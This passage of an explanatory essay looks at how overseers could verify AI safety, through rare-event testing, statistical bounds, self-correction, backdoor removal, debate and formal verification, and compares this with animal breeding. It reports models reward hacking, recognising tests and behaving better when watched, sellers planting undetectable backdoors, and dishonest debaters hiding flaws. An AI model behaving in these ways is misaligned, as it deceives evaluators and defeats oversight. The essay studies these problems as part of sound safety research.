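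The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how developers score it. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same set-up and concluded that the artificial test environment caused most of the error, and changes in what users asked caused much less. Without the environment mismatch, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So even with the right questions, a test can mislead if the model's tools and surroundings are not realistic.

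They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear at a rate above about 0.003%, the lowest they expected to be able to detect. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur about 75,000 times a day.

Developers keep changing their models, but a clean record is evidence only about the version that produced it. Even fixing a known fault can introduce worse ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix could reduce reliability, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be to run it for a long time again. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

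A new AI model may differ from the last by far more than one repair. In OpenAI's data, 11 of the 20 misbehaviours became at least one and a half times more or less common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The old record was still informative, since the simulation by Williams and colleagues did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, on the measure they had chosen in advance. But a forecast that is usually right to within a factor of about two falls far short of a one-in-a-million bound on a new model.

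A developer might instead cite its record of producing safe models. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models that is 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that the eleventh is unsafe. This estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and developers are usually trying to make it more capable.

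Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and experiments provide evidence that models sometimes recognise tests. Suppose a model causes no harm in any of the three million trials but recognises 99% of them as tests. Only the other 30,000 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the bound weakens from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, more testing of the same kind is useless. The tester will usually not know how many of the tests the model recognised.

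Realistic tests help keep models from suspecting that they are being tested. In OpenAI's replayed conversations, models showed signs of suspicion about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. Such tests seem harder to build for the situations that matter most, because a developer has millions of ordinary conversations to replay but presumably none in which a model had a real opportunity to seize control of a power grid.

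### Getting more out of each test

When failures are rare, nearly all tests produce a harmless answer and provide little information. Several groups have looked for ways to focus testing on the dangerous cases while still estimating how likely those cases are.

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers by altering its internal activity to make those answers more likely, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer a thousand times as often as the original would, they count each occurrence as a thousandth of a case. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights, and it can easily miss harmful answers that the altered model rarely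 gives.

Another approach splits a rare event into less rare steps. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly bad answer, one in ten of those a worse one, and one in ten of those a terrible one, the chance of a terrible answer is one in 1,000, and each step is common enough to measure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used this idea on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without looking inside them (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026). They searched for prompts that make a model waste computing power by writing extremely long answers. At each stage they kept the prompts that had produced the longest answers and made small changes to them. They needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate.

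However, they generated the prompts by a mathematical procedure, and they warn that the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Their method also needs a harm that comes in degrees. An answer can grow gradually longer, for example, so the search's progress can be measured. If a model behaved normally until a prompt contained one particular phrase, the search would have no intermediate steps to follow.

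Liu and colleagues apply splitting to answers that a model is still writing. They copy the partial answers that seem likely to become harmful, drop some of the others, and weight the remaining answers so that the estimated probabilities stay correct. When they chose what to copy using a program that scores harmfulness, the method was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling on a story-writing task with a very small model. When they used the model's internal activity to guide the early choices, it was about twice as efficient. They only sorted this activity into clusters and did not try to interpret it, so the improvement required access to the model's internals but no understanding of them.

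These estimates can be badly wrong at the lowest probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in language models with one, two and four layers. Methods that searched for inputs often found none that triggered the event, so they estimated its probability as zero. A method that used the models' internal activity tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu could measure these errors because they had reference values for the true probabilities, which nobody is likely to have for a catastrophic failure of a large model.

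Testers can also extrapolate from the queries they have tried to a much larger number. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful response. They found that the highest probability in a batch rises predictably with the size of the batch, and used this to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Such forecasts are useful to a company about to expand a service from thousands of users to millions, but they give little protection if the new users ask for different kinds of things or if the model changes.

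### What prior knowledge is worth

Littlewood and Strigini's engineer got nearly all her confidence from what she believed before the test. That was legitimate if she had good reasons for those beliefs. But Bayes' theorem requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can defend such a detailed opinion. To address this, Littlewood and several colleagues later developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the part of her belief that she can justify and the calculation makes the most pessimistic assumption about the rest.

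Suppose she has examined a system's design and is confident to degree θ that it makes a certain harm impossible. She wants to be 95% sure that the harm occurs less than once per million tasks. If she is wrong about the design, the most pessimistic assumption is that the true rate is just above one in a million, because that is the unacceptable rate that tests are least likely to expose. Her initial odds of being right are θ to 1 − θ. A system that cannot cause the harm always passes *n* tests, while the barely unacceptable one passes with probability e^(−*n*/1,000,000), so a clean test multiplies her odds by e^(*n*/1,000,000). To be 95% sure she needs odds of 19 to 1, and therefore

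*n* = 1,000,000 × ln[19(1 − θ)/θ]

| Initial confidence that the design prevents the harm | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs about as many trials as the rule of three requires, while one who can justify starting at 90% needs only a quarter as many. An overseer can therefore work out how much testing a given piece of knowledge would save. The last row shows a danger, since anyone who claims to be 95% sure at the outset needs no tests at all. Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs must have a scientific foundation, and note that software engineers have often made great claims for their methods on little evidence.

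The knowledge might concern the mechanism inside a model. If researchers could show that a model's refusals depended only on what a request means, a test of one wording would apply to every other wording with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues paraphrased requests and found that wording does affect refusals in the small models they studied. The knowledge might also concern the system around the model, such as whether the computer it runs on is connected to machinery it could damage, which somebody can check without understanding the model.

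Using two safeguards can reduce testing even further if harm occurs only when both fail. About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show that one safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 times. If the two fail independently, 6,000 trials, half on each, support a combined failure rate of roughly one in a million. But, as with one model reviewing another's software, testing the safeguards separately cannot show that they fail independently, and testing them together to support the same rate would take about three million trials. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, programs written by separate teams failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

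Arguing that safeguards are independent therefore requires knowing something about how they work. The argument is much easier to make for a model and a mechanical stop than for two models. A 1991 draft of British guidance for nuclear power stations was cautious about software for this sort of reason. Under the draft, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to get the rest of the safety from separate safeguards.

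## Guarantees that do not require human comprehension

A clean test record can bound how often a system fails, but it doesn't show which inputs cause the failures. An overseer who knows that a program is wrong on 1% of its inputs cannot tell whether the input she cares about is one of them. For some calculations, she can still use the faulty program to get a reliable answer for any input, without looking inside it.

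### Correcting a program from outside

Suppose a function *f* multiplies a number from 0 to 99 by 37 and keeps the last two digits. A program *P* computes *f* correctly for 99 of the 100 inputs, but for 12 it returns 0 instead of 44. A user who wants *f*(12) but doesn't know where the fault is picks a random number *r* from 0 to 99, say 55. She runs the program on 12 + 55 = 67 and on 55, and gets 79 and 35. Subtracting gives 44, the right answer, although she never ran the program on 12.

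The method works because *f* is linear, meaning that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*), as long as she keeps only the last two digits throughout. She can therefore use

*f*(*x*) = *P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*)

which is right whenever both calls are right. Since *r* is equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers, so is *x* + *r*. Each call has a 1% chance of hitting the fault, so the answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. If she repeats the procedure three times with a new *r* and takes the majority answer, she goes wrong only if at least two of the three attempts do. The chance of that is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. Five repetitions bring it below 0.01%.

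The computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed this technique, called self-correction, around 1990. It works even if an enemy chose where the errors are, because neither call on its own reveals which *x* the user wants. But the program must treat each call separately. A program that remembered earlier calls could subtract one input from the other to work out *x*, then use it to give her a wrong answer.

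The technique also needs a function with the right structure. UC Riverside's *SelfTestingCorrecting* requires that adding a random element to any fixed input give another random element. The user must also be able to add and subtract correctly and know that the program is right on most inputs.

*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how she can check this last condition using the program itself. She picks random pairs of numbers and checks that *P*(*x*₁) + *P*(*x*₂) = *P*(*x*₁ + *x*₂). A program that always returned 0 would pass this test, so she also checks that raising the input by one raises the output by 37. She therefore needs to know at least one fact about the function, but she doesn't need a second, correct program to compare against.

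Warmbrand gives figures for multiplying two numbers and taking the remainder. About 18,000 rounds of testing are enough to reject any program that is wrong on more than one input in 16, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing to do so. If the program passes, the user splits each of her two numbers at random into two parts, has the program multiply the parts in all four combinations, and adds the results. She repeats this 166 times, for 664 calls to the program, and takes the majority answer. For any pair of numbers, the chance that this answer is wrong is about one in a million. By the rule of three, establishing a failure rate that low through testing alone would take three million trials without an error, and the rate would be only an average over all inputs.

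Nobody knows a comparable relation for most of what language models do. A user can't add a random request to a question about medicines and later subtract the random part from the answer. She could ask the question in 20 wordings and take the majority answer, but all 20 would be close to the original, so a fault that affects one may affect the rest.

### Removing a planted flaw without finding it

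*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) extends self-correction to models that someone may have sabotaged. In its example, a tax authority buys a model to flag suspicious returns. The model is 90% accurate, but the seller has secretly planted a flaw, called a backdoor, that makes it approve the returns of certain favoured people. Inspection may not reveal the backdoor, since Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any practical inspection. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues asked whether one could remove a backdoor without first detecting it.

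They define a backdoor broadly, as any procedure that picks, with malicious intent, one of the many functions accurate enough to be acceptable. A defence can only query the suspect model, though it sometimes also has a supply of correctly labelled examples, and it produces new predictions. It is secure if these are accurate and essentially the same whichever acceptable model the attacker chose. In the strictest version, the probability of any outcome may differ only negligibly from what it would be if the defender had drawn a model from a clean source of her own.

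One of their theorems covers functions of yes/no inputs, coded as +1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of patterns, each the product of some of the inputs. Suppose that all combinations of inputs are equally likely and that every weight in the true function is either zero or at least 0.3 in size, as in some small decision trees. If the suspect model's average squared error is at most 0.0025, the attacker cannot have shifted any weight by more than 0.1. In the suspect model, patterns missing from the true function then have weights of at most 0.1 in size, and the others have weights of at least 0.2 in size. A cut-off at 0.15 therefore gives the same list of patterns whatever the attacker did. The defender keeps the list, discards the attacker's weights, and estimates new ones from her own examples.

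Another theorem covers functions that are close to linear over a bounded region, such as a price that depends on a hundred measurements. Ordinary self-correction fails here because adding a random amount to the input may take it outside the region. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two points on a straight line with the input, each uniformly random on its own. They extrapolate along the line, repeat this several times and take the median. The method needs no labelled examples, but it greatly magnifies small errors. With 100 measurements and a model that is accurate to within 50 cents on most inputs, the method guarantees an answer only to within $1,000, and an attacker can still choose where in that range the answer falls. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce both problems by also assuming that the noise in the true data is not malicious.

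The defender can easily verify that the suspect model is accurate on average, but she usually has to assume that the world has the required structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary. If the right answers follow no pattern, knowing some of them doesn't help to predict the others, and cleaning the model takes about as much data as training a new one. The guarantee also covers only the attacker's influence, so the cleaned model may still make mistakes that an honestly trained model would make.

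The definition of a backdoor doesn't depend on who planted it, so the same defence would work against a model that learned to misbehave on rare inputs through training alone. But whether a request is dangerous is probably not a linear function of anything, and real requests are far from uniformly random. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether common real-world data have a structure that would allow such a defence.

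### Debate before a weaker judge

When a question has no convenient algebraic form, an overseer might have two AI systems argue about it, as Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. For example, one system submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function in it gives a wrong result. The first defends the function by citing the manual for a software library, and the second replies that the company uses a different version of the library. A person can check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the program.

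A dishonest debater can defeat this scheme by breaking an easy question into hard ones. For example, if a number is the product of two enormous primes, both systems can quickly establish that it isn't prime, because fast tests can show this without finding its factors. The dishonest system claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one range does, but the opponent cannot say which without finding a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also come up in experiments.

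*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the opponent's task. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it considers wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. It earns points only if it has the direction right, and in the last round a human decides. In the prime-number case, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. A prover that doesn't know where the factors are can't reliably improve on these estimates, so it gains very little.

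The theorem depends on how sensitive the argument is to mistakes. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that fails if any step fails, ρ is 100.

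With *d* levels of subclaims below the main question, an honest prover with a stable argument that it can fully support earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. The estimator can limit a prover that answers a fraction *c* of questions correctly to about *c*/ρ^(*d*+1), so the prover earns more by being right more often. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover for this, and the bound on the extra computation rises about eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so arguments have to be divided into a few parts at a time.

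If a correct argument is unstable, the prover may lose, but an incorrect argument loses on average whether or not it is stable. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting good arguments, which is usually the safer mistake, though it may rule out long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a proof-checking program handle such proofs.

The most important limitation for safety is that the result guarantees only average accuracy. If training reaches the right equilibrium and the other conditions hold, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, for a chosen small ε. With ε at 0.1%, up to one answer in 200 could still be wrong, possibly including the few that matter most. Unlike self-correction, the theorem doesn't turn a good average into a reliable answer for each input. It also assumes that the human judgement in the last round is sound, and doesn't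 prove that training a large model would reach the equilibrium.

An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and corrected the error. An overseer who relies on a theorem about a system she cannot understand also relies on someone having checked the theorem.

### Explaining to people and explaining to machines

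An overseer could also ask a capable system to explain itself. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, use a simple model to argue that this can fail even when both sides are honest, eager and able to communicate perfectly. The explainer knows a certain number of concepts, and the listener shares some of them. To explain something new, the explainer must find a shared concept and build a path from there. It doesn't know which concepts are shared, so it tries them one by one. If it knows *N* concepts, of which *K* are shared, the expected number of attempts is

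*N* / (*K* + 1)

An explainer with 300 concepts, ten of them shared, needs about 27 attempts on average to find a shared one. An explainer with 3,000 concepts and the same ten shared needs about 273. Each attempt takes time, and after enough failures it can be rational for both sides to give up even though they have concepts in common. They persist longer if they start confident about how much they share. More knowledgeable explainers may have less reason to begin.

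The result depends on the overlap staying fixed as the explainer's knowledge grows, and on the explainer searching blindly. Good teachers don't pick concepts at random. A system that has read most of what people have written may share more concepts with its listener than a human specialist does, and may be better at guessing what the listener knows. Truong and colleagues call their assumptions favourable to explanation because every concept connects directly to every other, but they don't consider an explainer that learns from the listener's replies. Their title also overstates what the model shows. If an explanation takes too long, the overseer can refuse the advice or check it some other way, and Truong and colleagues themselves recommend independent verification and track records.

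The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, is looking for explanations of neural networks that a program could check and use, even if they were as large as the network and no person could read them. A program might use such an explanation to estimate how often a network will do something catastrophic, including on inputs too rare to turn up in tests. It might also detect that a network is behaving well for an unusual reason. In the maze example, the explanation for the system's success in training might be that it follows the arrow and the arrow marks the exit. The program could then raise an alarm in any maze where the arrow did not mark the exit.

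Full mathematical proofs about large networks seem out of reach, so ARC wants something weaker. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, 2022) suggests assuming that two quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection, then revising the estimate to account for it. Such an estimate can be wrong, but each added connection should generally improve it.

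There may not always be an explanation to find. *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (Neyman, 2025) turns the hope that there is into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble strings of binary digits without losing information. For a circuit that works on 30 digits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles them like a random process, about 1,000 of their outputs will also end in ten zeros. If none did, this would be an almost impossible coincidence unless the circuit's structure caused it. The conjecture is that every circuit with no such outputs has a reasonably short explanation that a fast program can recognise, and that the program would accept no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

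Yampolskiy pointed out that some strings have no short description. ARC conjectures only that when a network does something that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there is a reason for it that a machine can check. Nobody has proved this, and even if it is true, someone would still have to find the explanation for a particular network at a cost that a developer would accept.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

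People who doubt that anyone can verify an AI system's safety often cite a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print a forbidden word. Take any other program, disable its printing, and add an instruction to print the forbidden word when it finishes. The modified program prints the word if and only if the original finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program will eventually finish, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

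Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used reasoning of this kind in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) to argue that no procedure can decide in general whether an AI will harm people. This is correct as a statement about all possible programs, but it leaves open whether someone can prove that a particular program is safe. An overseer can approve only programs that come with such a proof and reject the rest, including some safe ones. This is consistent with the theorem because she can reject a program without deciding whether it is harmful.

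In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, which few people would want to read, but a much smaller program can check every step.

Rice's theorem also does not apply to a single pass through a neural network, which always finishes after a fixed number of steps and has a finite number of possible inputs. A tester could in principle try every input, as with every position in noughts and crosses, but a language model has far too many. Nor does anyone know a method that quickly checks simple properties of common kinds of network in every case. An AI agent that runs indefinitely and writes its own programs is closer to the programs the theorem covers, but its developers can limit how long it runs and what it can run.

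### Guaranteed safe AI and the definition of harm

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying verification to advanced AI. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check by machine. Nobody has to understand the AI system or read the proof, but people have to judge whether the world model is accurate and whether the specification describes what they want.

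The specification for an AI system that controls an insulin pump might forbid it to deliver more than ten units in an hour. This is easy to verify, perhaps with a simple limiter between the system and the pump, but a pump that never delivered insulin would also satisfy it. Engineers could add a minimum dose, but the right minimum depends on what the patient has eaten and how much she has exercised, so the verifier needs a model of her body. If the model leaves out her kidney disease, which slows the removal of insulin, the pump may give her a fatal overdose even though the proof is valid.

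Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model does. He doubts that anyone can model the most worrying threats in enough detail, or gather the measurements such a model would need. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is relative to a world model, and propose models that represent their own uncertainty. This helps only with uncertainties that the modelers thought to include.

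Even a perfect world model would not determine what counts as harm. Suppose a company closes a factory after asking an AI system for advice, and the workers lose their jobs, customers pay less, and the town declines. The company, the union and the town council would each write a different specification, and if the company writes it alone, it may leave out harm to the town. Legislatures often avoid such disputes by using terms like "reasonable care" and leaving the courts to decide later what they mean, but verification requires a mathematical definition of harm in advance.

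A partial specification can still be useful. People who disagree about factories may agree that an AI system should not copy itself to another computer or open a dam's floodgates without permission, and engineers can state these rules fairly precisely. The narrower the system's job, the less there is to dispute. Carlsmith made a similar point about restricting a system's inputs. But many of the systems companies most want to sell are general assistants, and a short list of prohibitions leaves out most of the ways these could do harm.

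Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help build the world models and specifications. If AI drafts a specification with thousands of clauses, the overseer will again rely on something she can't fully follow, and a capable system that works to satisfy the specification may exploit any gap in it. She could have two other systems debate whether a clause is missing, but the person who judges the last round would still have to decide whether the disputed outcome was harmful.

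## Harm avoidance produced by breeding and evolution

A breeder can make animals safer without a mathematical definition of harm or any knowledge of genes or hormones. She has to recognise a bite and breed only from the animals that don't bite. This is selection, keeping the variants that score well and discarding the rest, and Boudry has it in mind when he compares AI developers to dog breeders. Whether his comparison holds is a separate dispute, but breeding has made some animals safer to live with. The best records of how it did so come from a fox farm in Siberia.

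### Breeding foxes for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Novosibirsk. He suspected that many of the differences between domestic and wild animals resulted from selection for tameness, and he wanted to see whether the same selection would produce them in foxes. His colleague Lyudmila Trut led the experiment for decades after he died in 1985.

Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes the procedure. The team started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. Once a month from the age of one month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke and handle it. At seven or eight months, when the foxes were sexually mature, the team sorted them into classes:

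- Class III foxes fled from people, or bit when handled.
- Class II foxes let people pet them but showed no friendliness.
- Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined at people.
- Class IE, the "domesticated elite", whimpered for attention and licked experimenters as dogs do. The team had to add this class in the sixth generation.

In the later years of the experiment, only about one male in 20 and one female in five became parents. The researchers didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people short, so that any change would come from breeding. To separate inheritance from upbringing, they gave newborn pups to other mothers and transplanted embryos. They concluded that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people.

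These figures are enough for a rough estimate of how fast such selection could work. Geneticists use a formula called the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents' average score lies above the average of their whole generation, *h*² is the share of the variation that parents pass on, and *R* is the improvement in the next generation. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 5% of males average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20% of females 1.40. *S* is the average of the two, 1.73, and multiplying it by an *h*² of 0.35 gives an improvement of about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. After four generations at that rate, the average fox would be tamer than 99% of the founders. The estimate is generous, because it assumes that parents pass on the whole genetic share and that selection never uses up the variation. But a breeder can calculate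 it from scores and pedigrees, without knowing what any gene does.

The real foxes also changed quickly. According to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, 2% of the foxes in the sixth generation were elite. Trut reports that 18% of pups were elite in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and 45,000 foxes, 70 to 80% were elite.

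The team later bred a second line from aggressive foxes for comparison, and these foxes threatened and attacked people. Selection can therefore make the same species tamer or more aggressive, depending on which behaviour the breeder selects for. In 2018 the geneticist Anna Kukekova and colleagues compared the genomes of tame, aggressive and ordinary farm foxes and found 103 regions that differed between them. By then breeders had been producing tame foxes for half a century, and it is still unclear what most of those regions do.

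Trut writes that the aggression of the herd's wild ancestors "entirely disappeared". This is a strong claim for animals that spent most of their lives in cages and met people briefly, in much the same way each time. The herd numbered 700 in 1996. Even if none of these animals had been found to bite, the rule of three would only put the share of biters in such a population below about one in 230. Trut and others raised several pups at home and found them good-tempered and devoted, but that is too few to show how often such a pet would bite a child.

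Trut's team scored the foxes only on friendliness to people, and the foxes did not become gentle in general. When the team put pups together in an enclosure, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention. A review of fur-farm animals, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, concludes that domestication typically changes how readily an animal performs a behaviour rather than removing the behaviour. When chickens' wild ancestors were bred for reduced fear of humans, they became calmer but stayed just as keen to perch and bathe in dust. If aggression works the same way, a tame animal can still attack, but it takes more to provoke it.

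### Traits nobody selected for

Belyaev and Trut selected their foxes only for tameness, but other traits changed too. White patches, floppy ears and curled tails appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, and shorter legs and misaligned jaws some generations later. Pups began to fear unfamiliar things at nine weeks or later instead of six, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, the foxes' resting level of stress hormones was little more than half that of a control group, and after about 30 it had halved again. Fur farmers had tried for decades to get foxes to breed more than once a year. A few of Trut's vixens mated twice a year, though no pup from an out-of-season mating survived to adulthood.

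Belyaev proposed that the genes controlling fear and aggression also help control an animal's development, so selecting for behaviour also changes the body. Many biologists took the foxes as proof of a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that come with tameness in many species.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, challenged this interpretation. They traced the founders' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late 1800s. A promoter of the industry sent 65 pairs to the Soviet Union in 1928. Photographs from the island in the 1920s show a man holding a silver fox in his arms, and the island's breeders had deliberately selected for white markings. Floppy ears occurred there too. Belyaev's selection therefore can't have created these traits,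 though it may have made them more common. Lord and colleagues collected figures for some of them:

| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The large differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, because both populations descend from a small number of animals, and in small populations a trait can become common by luck. If the same genes caused tameness and white patches or curled tails, the tamer foxes within the tame line should be more likely to have those features. Lord and colleagues found no data showing this.

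Lord and colleagues found no record that the Canadian farmers had deliberately bred for tameness. But frightened foxes often refused to breed in captivity or killed their young, and experts at the time linked docility to larger litters, so farmers who just wanted more pelts would have favoured calm foxes anyway. Charles Darwin called this unconscious selection. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* (Del Savio and Mameli, 2020) explains that people who keep the animals they prize can transform a breed without intending to.

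Other researchers objected. In *Why Are These Foxes Tame?* (The New York Times, 2019), Kukekova said that old photographs of friendly foxes were not scientific evidence, and that there was no evidence that the Canadian foxes sought people out as Belyaev's did. The biologist Adam Wilkins called the paper "deeply flawed" because species could share a syndrome without all showing the same traits. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Wright and colleagues thought Lord and colleagues' criteria too strict and defended a small core of shared traits, but agreed that there was little evidence that the same genes caused them. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the data were still insufficient.

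None of the critics denies that selection made the foxes tamer. The foxes' history helps explain why this happened so fast, because selection can only work with differences that already exist. *Human Social Evolution* notes that most of the founders were fearful, aggressive or both, but a few were calmer and more curious, and Belyaev could breed from these. He had less success with river otters caught in the wild. According to Trut, only eight of 50 contributed to the next generation, and Lord and colleagues report that the project was abandoned. The Novosibirsk foxes were probably not exceptional, however. In *Missing History of a Modern Domesticate*, Rando, Kukekova and colleagues (2024) analysed DNA from 369 foxes in ten captive populations and found that they had much the same origins as farmed foxes elsewhere.

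The dispute about the other traits is harder to settle, and biologists are still proposing new explanations. An overseer who relied on selection would have a similar problem. She could see that the behaviour she scored had improved, and might notice other changes, but without some knowledge of the mechanism she couldn't tell which of them came with the improvement and which came by chance. Floppy ears are harmless and easy to see, but nobody would have noticed the change in stress hormones without measuring them.

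### Dog bites

People have lived with dogs for at least 14,000 years. They bred some dogs to guard, hunt or fight, but a dog that attacked its own household probably didn't live long or leave many pups. The effect of this selection is visible when people raise dogs and wolves in the same way. Márta Gácsi and colleagues (2005) compared hand-raised pups of both species when they were a few weeks old, and found that the wolf pups were more inclined to avoid people and behaved aggressively even towards an experimenter they knew.

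Americans keep between 80 and 90 million dogs. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 468 deaths from dog attacks between 2011 and 2021, an average of 43 a year, or about one for every two million dogs. The annual number varied considerably and reached 81 in 2021. Nonfatal injuries are far more common. The best-known national estimate of all bites, by Julie Gilchrist and colleagues, comes from a telephone survey conducted from 2001 to 2003. It put the total at 4.5 million a year, of which about 885,000 needed medical attention. Americans then kept a little over 60 million dogs, so there was roughly one bite a year for every 14 dogs, and one needing medical attention for every 70.

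Dogs are therefore very safe by the definition used earlier if the harm in question is death, but not especially safe if it is any bite. This safety is only partly due to breeding. Owners also train their dogs, keep them on leads and shut them in another room when small children visit, and the authorities may order a dangerous dog to be put down.

One reason that selection leaves some harm behind is that it gets weaker as the harm gets rarer. Suppose a gene variant makes a dog dangerous only if the dog inherits two copies, one from each parent, and breeders remove every dangerous dog before it has pups. If the variant makes up a fraction *q* of all copies of the gene, then a fraction *q*² of dogs are dangerous. After *n* generations of this selection the fraction *q* falls to

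*q* / (1 + *nq*)

If *q* starts at one half, a quarter of the dogs are dangerous. Halving *q* takes two generations and cuts that share to one in 16. If *q* starts at 1%, only one dog in 10,000 is dangerous, but halving *q* takes 100 generations. Nearly all the remaining copies are in dogs that behave well, so a breeder who judges only by behaviour has no reason to exclude them. A genetic test would identify these dogs, but someone would first have to find the gene.

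A dog's aggression depends on many genes and on how people treat it, which makes the rare dangerous dog even harder to identify. Knowing the breed doesn't help much. Kathleen Morrill, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues (2022) surveyed the owners of more than 18,000 dogs and found that breed explained only about 9% of the variation in behaviour between individuals.

A disease can also undo the effects of breeding. Rabies attacks the brain and can make a friendly dog bite anyone in reach. The World Health Organization estimates that it kills about 59,000 people a year, nearly all of them infected by dogs. Thousands of years of breeding did not prevent this, presumably because a dog's ancestry has little to do with whether it gets infected. Vaccination can prevent it, and the United States eliminated the form of rabies that circulates among dogs in 2007. Louis Pasteur, who made the first rabies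 vaccine in the 1880s, didn't fully understand the mechanism either, because the virus was too small to see with his microscopes. But he knew that an infectious agent caused the disease and was present in the nervous system, so he knew where to intervene.

### Cassava and its poison

Customs can also evolve by selection. People do the same task in different ways and copy those who seem to do well, so a useful practice may spread even if nobody knows why it works. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, uses cassava as a leading example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

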